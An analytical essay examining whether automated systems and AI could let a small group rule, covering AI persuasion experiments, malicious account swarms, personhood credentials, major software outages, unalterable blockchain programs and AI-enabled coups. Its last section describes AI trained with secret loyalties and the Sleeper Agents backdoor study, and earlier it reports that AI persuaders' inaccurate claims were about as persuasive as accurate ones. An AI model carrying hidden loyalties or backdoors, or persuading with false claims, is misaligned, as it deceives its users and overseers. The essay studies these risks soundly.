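| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them. They matched it only when the researchers slowed it to human typing speed and cut its replies from about 294 words to 55. These limits also reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the persuaders, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

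The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

These are large effects for one conversation, but most of the change in opinion faded. The researchers recontacted participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A lasting shift of 1.9 points on an agreement scale doesn't mean that 1.9% of people changed sides, let alone their votes. A ruler who relied on such conversations would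 have to repeat them, and nobody yet knows whether the effects would build up.

Volunteers in a paid study will also read long messages that they might ignore on a phone. Hackenburg and colleagues note that getting people to see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is. Finding an audience is a serious obstacle for somebody running fake accounts, but less so for a company whose chatbot people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, some of them to discuss politics. The company controls which positions its chatbot is trained to support, and could slant the answers these users already receive.

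Whether persuasive AI would help a few people rule depends on how many of their rivals also have it. If two parties both use it, much of the effect may cancel out, and small charities or protest groups could gain skilled advocates they couldn't otherwise afford. If one group controls the only chatbots a population can use, its rivals can't use AI to oppose it. Persuasion therefore helps make the independence premise true mainly where the unity premise is already true, as it largely is in a state that decides which chatbots people may use.

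These systems aren't narrow AI in Suarez's sense, since people could use the same model to argue about policy and to raise money for charity. Evidence about them supports a warning about more general AI, but not the claim that credit-scoring programs and spam bots are enough to let a few people control society. The 2016 election is a closer comparison for the simpler bot accounts of 2008, and it gives little reason to think those bots could win a population's consent.

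### Swarms of invented people

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns about combining persuasive models with networks of fake accounts. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. One operator might run thousands of such accounts. Because each could write differently, they would be harder to catch with detectors that look for copied text or synchronised posting.

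The main danger they describe is a false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If 50 neighbours independently complain about a new road, their agreement is evidence about the road, but it adds nothing if one person invented them all. A swarm could join many communities and adopt each one's slang, so that the agreement seemed to come from people with nothing else in common.

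Swarms could also help those in power without persuading anyone. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that when people can't tell who is real, they may fall silent, move to private groups or pay attention only to celebrities and well-known politicians. Public discussion would then become more like broadcasting, with a few speakers and a large audience. But they also say that the same confusion could send readers back to professional journalists, and that the harms depend on how platforms, media and governments respond. Much of their argument is about what swarms could do, and they don't measure any swarm's effect on an election. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, likewise calls the full capabilities of such swarms "emerging rather than entrenched".

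### A network for verified humans

Suarez's remedy was a new encrypted network that only verified humans could enter, with the help of a few "tame" bots. Such a network needs a way for people to prove they are human, preferably without telling every website who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work.

A person first passes a check at an issuer, such as a government office, that remote software can't pass, perhaps by appearing in person with a document. The issuer gives each person only one credential, which is kept on their phone. When a website requires proof, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The phone also produces a pseudonym that is always the same on that site but different on every other site. The site can then limit each person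 to one account and keep out people it has banned, but neither the site nor the issuer can connect that account with the person's activity elsewhere.

Allowing only one forum account per credential would make swarms much more expensive, because an operator who wants 10,000 accounts would need 10,000 people's credentials. If people rented theirs out for $50 each, that would cost $500,000, which a large company or a government could still pay. The credential also doesn't show who is typing, since a verified person can paste in whatever a chatbot writes.

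Useful bots are a further difficulty for a network meant only for humans. Many people now want software to check an order or make a booking for them, and according to Help Net Security, monthly visits by AI bots to login pages rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026. A strictly human network would shut these assistants out, while one that admitted them would have to tell a real assistant from a malicious program that had copied its name. Most sites are far from being able to do this. When DataDome sent ten kinds of simulated bot to popular websites, 65.3% of the sites failed to detect any of them.

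Only parts of the remedy exist. The best-known private scheme, World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, photographs people's irises to check that each person registers only once. By late 2025 it said it had verified more than 15 million of the roughly six billion people online. Regulators in several countries had by then restricted it over its handling of biometric data. The Canadian province of British Columbia offers a digital Person Credential, which Adler and colleagues consider especially relevant. European Union law requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is meant to let people prove a single fact, such as being over 18, but its main purpose is to establish who someone is. It doesn't create a human-only network.

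### Who issues the credentials

If people needed a credential to speak online, the issuer could stop someone from speaking there by refusing to grant or renew one, even though the cryptography would prevent it from tracing what people said. A government could use that power against a critic, much as American sanctions cut judges off from their bank cards. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people online have no official identification, and that rules requiring real names endanger dissidents who rely on anonymity. In 2025, China introduced a national online identity system that links accounts to legal identities. It is officially voluntary, but it offers no anonymity from the state.

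Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers, so that a person refused by one can go to another. This would help if the issuers were independent and websites accepted them all. It would also weaken the limit on fake accounts, because a person could collect one credential from each issuer. In a one-party state, the ruling party could direct every issuer and even create credentials for people who don't exist. The privacy rules that protect real users would make the invented ones hard to identify. Outsiders might notice that there were more credentials than adults, but only if the issuers published honest totals.

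The remedy also does little about the people Suarez feared. Keeping bots out of a network doesn't change who owns it, who decides which posts appear first, or who sets the cutoff for a mortgage. Those people would pass a test of being human. So would the employees of the Internet Research Agency, though each of them would have had fewer accounts.

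## Whether a few people could keep automated systems working and under control

Even with obedient police and a contented public, a ruling group would still depend on its software. When the software broke, someone would have to notice the fault, find the cause and fix it. Someone would also have to know enough about the society to tell the software what to do. The independence premise therefore holds only if a few people, or helpers they can easily replace, can do this work. In Suarez's worst case they fail, and the bots keep running after everyone has lost control of them.

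### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can make the remaining people more important. Designers often automate a job because they think people are slow and unreliable, but leave people the tasks that are too hard for the designers to automate. In a chemical plant or a cockpit, those tasks are usually watching the machinery and taking over when it goes wrong.

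It is hard for a person to monitor an automated system or to check its decisions. Experiments on attention have shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Companies buy computers that decide faster than a person and take more into account, so an operator can't check the decisions as the computer makes them.

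Taking manual control requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator steadies the process with a few small adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then has to compensate. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over from a failing computer has no such time, and probably faces an unusual fault. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would never have those skills. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

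Later evidence mostly supports her. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but without the computer many had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics, led by Krzysztof Budzyń, compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after they had begun using it to spot growths. The share of patients in whom they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else that changed between the two periods may have caused the drop.

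Suarez expected a "caste of high-tech priests" who alone understood the systems. Bainbridge's argument suggests that the priests would gradually stop understanding them too. In April 2020 New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's 40-year-old unemployment system was struggling with claims from the pandemic. A ruling group could keep its experts' skills up by paying for simulators and regular practice, but it would then need trainers and enough operators to take turns. If it let the number of experts fall, each of them could demand more.

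Operators can also resist quietly. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a chain of small oversights.

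Knight's routing program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The program contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

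In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. To switch the new code on, the programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function they intended to delete at the same time. But a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

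When the programme opened, seven servers handled the orders correctly. The eighth read the same flag, ran Power Peg and kept sending orders, because it received no signal that it had already bought or sold enough. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

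From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails naming the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts and employees didn't usually read them. After the market opened at 9.30, senior staff saw a huge position building up and couldn't quickly tell where it came from. In one attempt to stop it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

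One person could have disconnected Knight's eight servers in minutes, but nobody there knew what was wrong, and the firm had no written procedure for when to disconnect them. A small ruling group could have the same problem even if its technicians were loyal. But the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode, so Knight is better evidence that a badly run group would fail than that every small group would.

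### One missing value and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious fault crashes the whole computer. The company regularly sends its customers' machines small files describing new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files did so much damage.

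In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the code that used these rules supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because the early rules and the tests had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a comparison in the 21st field. The software tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The program that checked new rules had approved this one because it was written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

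CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) dates the faulty file to 04:09 UTC and the corrected version to 05:27, only 78 minutes later. But many crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction. Someone had to start each of them in a special mode, find the bad file and delete it. If the disk was encrypted, they might need a recovery key first. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the faulty file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, though many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

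At Duke Health in North Carolina, 40,000 machines received the bad file, and each took five to eight minutes to fix, according to The Star's *A medical drama unfolded at US hospital* (2024). By its count, 22,000 machines crashed and the other 18,000 would have crashed if anyone had restarted them. Becker's Hospital Review's *The questions health system CIOs have after the global IT outage* reverses these two figures. Either way, the repairs came to between 3,300 and 5,300 hours of work, and more than 300 staff did nearly all of it within 72 hours.

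Daphne Sashin (2024), in *How Penn Medicine teams stepped up when computers went down*, describes how more than 400 employees set out to repair over 50,000 workstations and 5,500 servers in and around Philadelphia. Nurses and one hospital's chief executive helped, while clinical staff switched to paper forms that many had never used. Delta Air Lines also had to repair its systems by hand, and the program that matches crews with flights took the longest to recover. Delta's chief executive said the airline had reset 40,000 servers and lost $500 million in five days, according to OPB's *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024).

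If all 8.5 million machines had taken as long as Duke's, repairing them would have taken between 700,000 and 1.1 million hours, a full working week for some 18,000 to 28,000 people. The real total was probably lower, because some computers recovered after a restart and technicians could automate part of the work on cloud servers. Still, a few people at one company caused the failure and a few could correct the file, but undoing the effects took thousands of people in other organisations. Many helped willingly. Duke's staff signed up for extra work, and Penn's came in on their days off. Rulers whose technicians did only what was required would have waited longer for the repairs.

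CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, so a bad one should crash a few machines before it reaches the rest. The company also lets customers choose when to accept new rules. A ruling group could insist on the same precautions and use several suppliers. WakeMed, another North Carolina hospital group, didn't use CrowdStrike and had no outage. But a ruling group with several suppliers would have to keep several sets of experts loyal.

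### Repairs in the cloud

Large failures have continued. The software company Control Plane counted 18 major cloud outages between January and 10 November 2026 and 62 since January 2020, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). That leaves 44 for the six years before 2026, or about seven a year. Some of the increase may come from more thorough counting.

Two days after that count ended, Microsoft's email service failed around the world for 23 hours and 50 minutes. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) gives the company's account. A fix that Microsoft had made in July contained a bug that caused no trouble until newer servers increased the load. Microsoft then moved traffic from Teams, its meetings program, back to the gateway servers that also handled email. When some of those servers failed, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded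 them too. At its peak, the fault affected more than 80% of the servers. Some British hospitals cancelled operations. About 430 million people use Microsoft 365, which includes the email service.

The cause was much like those at Knight and CrowdStrike, in that a routine change exposed an old mistake that tests had missed. *The Outage Flu of 2026* (CityNews, 2026) describes a similar case from the following day, when replacing a router at the US aviation regulator led to the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years.

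Undoing the change wasn't enough to fix the outage, so Microsoft's engineers disconnected servers in batches, corrected the code and restarted them. The repair was difficult. Khaleej Times' *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?* (2026) quotes a consultant who said that servers had stopped responding again when traffic returned. But nobody had to visit each hospital with a recovery key. When organisations move their software to the cloud, one company's engineers can do repairs that once needed staff in every building.

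That trend supports the independence premise more than anything in the CrowdStrike case does, because it reduces the number of people who must cooperate to restore a service, though not to zero. Power failures, lightning and broken cooling systems caused several of the year's outages, and repairing those requires electricians and mechanics on site. Keeping a country's systems running probably still requires many thousands of skilled people, spread among competing companies. Although they are a small part of the population, a ruling group would have a large number of people to watch.

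### What the rulers would not know

Software that works still needs sensible instructions. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could direct a whole economy sensibly, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Such facts change daily and are lost when officials combine them into statistics. Prices let people use one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine.

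In an essay published in 1967, the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a computer could now solve the planner's equations in less than a second. Today's computers could also collect far more data than Hayek imagined, but they have to get accurate figures from people who may not know them precisely or may gain by lying. A defender of Suarez has a better reply, which is that rulers don't have to plan the economy. Hayek's argument shows how hard it is for a few people to make every decision, but the rulers in Suarez's argument need to make only those that matter to them. China's ruling party left much of the economy to markets after 1978 and stayed in power.

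The political scientist James Scott raised a different problem in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Governments simplify what they govern so they can measure it, then try to make reality match the simplification. In the 18th and 19th centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woods with rows of spruce that were easy to count and cut. The first generation grew well, but some later plantings yielded 20% to 30% less, partly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil healthy.

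Scott thought formal systems survive because people quietly do things the rules leave out. Workers can prove this by following every rule to the letter. Parisian taxi drivers with a grievance sometimes all obeyed the entire traffic code at the same time, which stopped the city's traffic. This is a serious problem for the independence premise, because software can make officials follow a rule and record that they did, but it can't easily make them use good judgement in cases the rule doesn't fit. Rulers who could secure only obedience would get officials who follow the rules literally, even when that stops the system from working.

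Surveillance might even leave rulers worse informed. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that autocrats lack the corrections that elections and a free press provide, and that machine learning may hide this problem from them. A program learns from data that censorship and fear have distorted. Its predictions then guide officials, and the results of their actions become new data that seem to confirm the predictions.

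An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone lying. Two districts each have 100,000 residents, 1,000 of whom oppose the government. The police check 20,000 people in the first district and 10,000 in the second, so they arrest about 200 opponents in the first and 100 in the second. A program that measures disloyalty by arrests reports that the first district is twice as disloyal and recommends sending two-thirds of the checks there. If the police do that, next year's figures will look the same. An analyst who divided arrests by checks would find a rate of 1% in both districts, but someone has to request that calculation, and the first district's police chief may not want it done.

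### Why bad government may be enough

Rulers may not mind governing badly if they stay in power. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated harvests, and the state took grain from villages based on those figures. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Mao Zedong lost some influence over economic policy for a few years but remained leader until he died in 1976. North Korea's government also survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people or more.

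The knowledge objection therefore weakens Suarez's conclusion less than it first seems to. His warning that a few people might run society would still matter if they ran it badly. But the rulers would have to judge threats to themselves correctly, and people planning a coup have even more reason to hide the truth than a farmer with a poor harvest.

Neither famine is much evidence for the independence premise, though, because both governments relied on many people. Mao had millions of party members and a large army, and North Korea kept feeding its soldiers and officials first. These cases show that rulers can survive terrible mistakes when enough armed and organised people stay loyal. If software made the same mistakes, its owners would depend on those people more, at least until the software worked again.

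### When the only person with the password dies

Suarez's example of the worst case was a company's bot whose password was lost when the only person who knew it died. The collapse of QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, seemed to be such a case. Its founder, Gerald Cotten, died in India in December 2018. The company told its customers that most of their money was in offline wallets and that only Cotten had known the passwords.

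Ernst & Young, the accounting firm that a court had appointed to oversee the company's affairs, reported in 2019 that the wallets had held almost nothing since April 2018. In June 2020 staff of the Ontario Securities Commission concluded that Cotten had been running "an old-fashioned fraud wrapped in modern technology". He had opened accounts under false names, credited them with money that didn't exist and traded with his own customers. Those trades caused about C$115 million of the losses. He lost more of the customers' money on other exchanges and spent some on himself. The company owed C$215 million to more than 76,000 clients, and the trustee recovered C$46 million.

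Quadriga is evidence of the danger of one man having complete control, since nobody else at the company could check what he did with the money. It isn't evidence of a bot escaping, because a lost password usually leaves money stuck rather than letting a program run out of control. The passwords may not even have been lost. In February 2019 the exchange accidentally sent 103 bitcoins to wallets it said it couldn't open, and in December 2022 somebody moved about that amount out of them.

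A closer test took place in San Francisco in July 2008, less than a month before Suarez spoke there. Terry Childs, an engineer who had built the network carrying much of the city government's data, refused to give his managers the passwords. The network kept working, but for 12 days nobody else could change its settings. Childs had set up the equipment so that a reset would also erase its settings, which made forcing a way in risky. He was in jail when he finally gave the mayor the passwords, and a jury later convicted him.

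For those 12 days, the city had roughly what Suarez described, a working system that its owner couldn't control. But the network did only what it had done before, and the city still owned the building, the cables and the power supply. If Childs had died, engineers could have replaced his settings device by device, though this would have been expensive and interrupted services. Owners locked out of a bot could likewise rebuild it once they preferred the expense and disruption to leaving it running.

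### Programs that nobody can change

Some programmers have deliberately built systems with no password to lose. A blockchain is a record that thousands of computers keep jointly, each checking the others' copies. The Ethereum blockchain can store programs as well as payments, and a programmer can publish a program there that nobody, including its author, can alter.

Tornado Cash, the best-known example to reach the courts, hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, into a common pool and receive a secret code. Later they withdraw the same amount to a new address, using the same kind of zero-knowledge proof as a personhood credential to hide which deposit was theirs. In May 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main pools. People used the service for ordinary privacy and for crime. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August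 2022, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million.

The sanctions made Tornado Cash harder to use but didn't stop it. Its website disappeared, and the code-hosting company GitHub removed its files. Many of the businesses that assemble Ethereum's transactions refused to include any that involved it, but enough others included them for the pools to keep working. Six users sued the Treasury. A trial judge ruled against them in 2023, but in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans decided the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block foreigners' property, and the court held that code nobody can own, control or keep others from using is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

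Governments could still punish the developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the more serious charges. Such prosecutions can't alter the pools, though they may discourage other programmers.

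Tornado Cash is better evidence for Suarez's worst case than Quadriga, because the program kept running against the wishes of a powerful government. But it is poor evidence that a few people could rule through software. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they stress that whoever is in control must be able to change those goals when circumstances change. The developers of Tornado Cash gave up that ability. They couldn't have used the pools to favour their friends. Similarly, a government that put its tax system into unalterable code couldn't raise taxes in a war.

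### Programs that react to one another

People can also lose control when every program has an owner and works as intended. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. Some shares traded for a cent, and others for $100,000.

According to a joint report that the two American market regulators published that September, an investment fund had started a program at 2.32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the main share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the fund told the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about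 200 to their combined holdings. This trading looked like heavy demand, so the selling program sped up.

A simplified model shows why this can get out of hand. Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. The amount it sells next is then

next minute's sales = 0.09 × (20,000 + *m* × this minute's sales)

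If each contract changes hands five times, sales settle at about 3,300 a minute. At ten times, they settle at 18,000. Above about 11 times, which is 1 divided by 0.09, they never settle, and the program sells faster every minute until it has nothing left to sell. The fund's managers could know their own 9%, but not *m*, the number of times each contract changed hands, because it depended on other firms' programs, which they couldn't see.

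At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The Chicago exchange disputed that one large order had caused the crash. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, saying his fake orders had contributed to it, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. People still disagree about how much the large order and Sarao's fake orders each contributed, which suggests that such a system is hard to understand.

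Within weeks the regulators introduced five-minute trading pauses for any large company's shares that moved by 10% in five minutes. They later replaced these with price bands outside which a share can't trade. On 24 August 2015 the new rules halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which probably made it harder to work out what some of the funds were worth. But the rules also show that people can limit programs whose combined behaviour they can't predict. Whoever sets those limits has more power over the market than the owners of the trading programs.

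### Who could cut the power

A program needs a computer, electricity and a network connection to run, and usually somebody has to pay for them, so whoever controls any of these can stop the program.

| System | What keeps it running | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's bot | Servers and somebody to pay the bill | The company, its hosting provider or a court |
| Trading programs | Capital and access to an exchange | The firm, its broker or the exchange |
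| A botnet | Infected computers that nobody has cleaned | The computers' owners, or network companies and police acting together |
| Tornado Cash | Ethereum's computers and its users' fees | The people who run most of those computers, if they agreed |

An orphaned company bot would probably stop when a payment card expired or a landlord cleared the building. It might last longer if another program paid its bills automatically, but an accountant or a bank could still cancel the payments. Botnets avoid these bills by using other people's machines. Conficker, which began to spread in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers and made them check a new list of web addresses each day for instructions. A group of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered the addresses first. Conficker's creators never made much use of it. A decade later it was still running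 on hundreds of thousands of neglected computers, but for most of that time it had done little except try to copy itself. It is probably the closest thing to the bot that Suarez described.

Even a blockchain depends on the people who run it. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment program on Ethereum, and took about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency. Most of the people running Ethereum's computers agreed to install new software that moved the money back, in effect breaking a promise not to rewrite the record. A minority refused and kept running the old version, which became a separate currency. The people running Ethereum's computers could in principle override Tornado Cash in the same way, but it is hard to get thousands of people in different countries to agree, and many would consider it a betrayal of Ethereum's purpose.

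Useful systems are harder to keep under control because people can't easily shut them down for long. A hospital can return to paper for a day, and exchanges can stop trading for five minutes with little harm, but closing exchanges for a month would leave companies and pension funds unable to raise or withdraw money. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, and that a program can disrupt people's control without gaining any itself. Knight, for example, lost control of its router while regulators kept control of the market. Whether people could keep control at the higher level depends partly on whether they maintain another way to do the work. At Penn, a nurse manager had reorganised a box of paper forms not long before the computers failed.

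## What more general AI changes in the argument

Narrow software leaves a ruling group dependent on the people who use force, repair what breaks and decide cases that the rules don't cover. This is the largest gap in Suarez's argument, and AI that can do many kinds of work might close it. How capable the AI would have to be depends on which workers it must replace. Software has been replacing benefits clerks since the 1980s, but it can't yet replace officers who search houses.

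### From fixed rules to superintelligence

The five premises don't all gain from the same advances in software.

| Kind of software | Example | Premises it strengthens most | Work it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Robodebt's averaging | Delegation, concentration | Anything the rules don't cover |
| Trained classifiers | Facial recognition | Delegation, exclusion | Acting on what the software finds |
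| General agents | A language model that writes and tests programs | Unity, independence | Physical work and checking the agents |
| Expert-level AI with capable robots | None yet | Independence | Choosing the goals |
| Superintelligence | None yet | Independence | Possibly nothing |

A trained classifier sorts cases using patterns learned from examples. Classifiers extend delegation to decisions that fixed rules can't handle, such as recognising a face. They are also often opaque, which makes their decisions harder to contest. They make the people in control slightly more independent of human staff. Chinese police forces, for example, hired fewer people after buying facial recognition.

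General agents make a larger difference because one model can do several jobs. Each government system has its own specialists, and a small team that wants to run all the systems has to win over or replace each group. A team the size of DOGE could do far more with agents able to read each agency's old code, answer its letters and deal with its unusual cases. But if anyone can buy the same agents, the team's opponents can use them too, for example to search government records for evidence of wrongdoing.

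*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines general AI as AI that does better than at least 90% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Even AI that capable could not guard a prison on its own, so a ruler who wanted to do without people would also need robots.

Superintelligence would remove a ruler's remaining need for other people, but it might also undermine the premise that a few people would hold power. If it pursued goals its owners hadn't chosen, they would have no more power than anyone else. Rule by a few is therefore most plausible with AI that is capable enough to replace a ruler's helpers but still obeys the ruler.

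### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

The best systems of late 2026 are general agents. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures them by their *time horizon*, the number of hours a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer time horizons, so nobody knows how much further the newest models have got.

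The bots in Suarez's talk couldn't do anything like this. A toll-collection program can't find a fault in its own code, let alone do the equivalent of two working days of repairs. A 2026 model was also more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations.

The measurement has limits that matter to a would-be ruler. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and a program can usually check whether the answer is right, but officials often have to work without any such check. A 50% success rate is also a low standard, which a ruler could tolerate for drafting speeches but not for running a payment system. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each of ten linked tasks, it will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts, unless something catches its failures. At 99% per task, it will succeed about nine times in ten.

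Organisations also don't let agents do everything they are capable of. Few of the firms in the Bank of England's 2026 survey had given agents broad autonomy. The independence premise is stronger than it was in 2008, mainly for office work and software repairs, but the systems now in use still rely on people for almost everything that involves force.

### Coups with few or no accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Like Suarez, they fear the people who instruct the software, and their argument does not require the AI to seek power for itself.

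AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) opens with a discussion of how people stage coups without AI. Plotters normally need other people to obey them, or at least not interfere. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers want to avoid fighting one another and will join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to capture a broadcaster early and announce that they have already succeeded.

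South Korea showed how much depends on the people who receive the orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers did as little as they could, and within hours 190 legislators met and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the legislators had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted passively.

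Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways in which advanced AI could remove this protection:

- *Loyalty to one leader.* Soldiers and officials owe obedience to the law as well as to their superiors. A head of government who replaced them with AI could have it built to obey him alone.
- *Secret loyalties.* Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve him while appearing to serve its customers. If an army put the model in its robots, they could pass every test and turn on the government later. A model that helped to build its successors might also pass the loyalty on.
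- *Exclusive access.* A few people at a company or in a government could be the only users of the most capable AI for months, and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons while their opponents had nothing comparable.

Some evidence suggests that secret loyalties are technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the researchers had planted it themselves and knew what to look for. Writing faulty code in a given year is also much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, which would have to work in situations the plotter hadn't foreseen.

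According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), the most advanced AI will exist first inside the companies that develop it. A company that uses its best model for AI research gets further ahead of its competitors, and may then have less reason to sell that model. Stix and colleagues warn that the company could use this exclusive access to accumulate power without outsiders noticing. They recommend that companies control which employees can use such systems and tell selected government agencies what the systems can do.

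Stix and colleagues don't extend this concern to ordinary bots. They leave small, specialised systems out of their report because these are usually less likely to pose severe risks when a company uses them internally. That counts somewhat against Suarez's argument, but the report covers accidents and power struggles that begin inside AI companies, not a scorecard that millions of borrowers have to pass.

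The coup argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military command, strategy, public administration, persuasion, hacking and weapons development. Its central step is replacing a ruler's human helpers. Partial automation can let the irreplaceable helpers who remain demand more, but if AI replaced all of them, the ruler would no longer have to fear that they would make demands or refuse orders. Suarez described the same mechanism for soldiers in his 2013 talk, but the bots in his 2008 talk can't replace a general, a minister or a repair crew.

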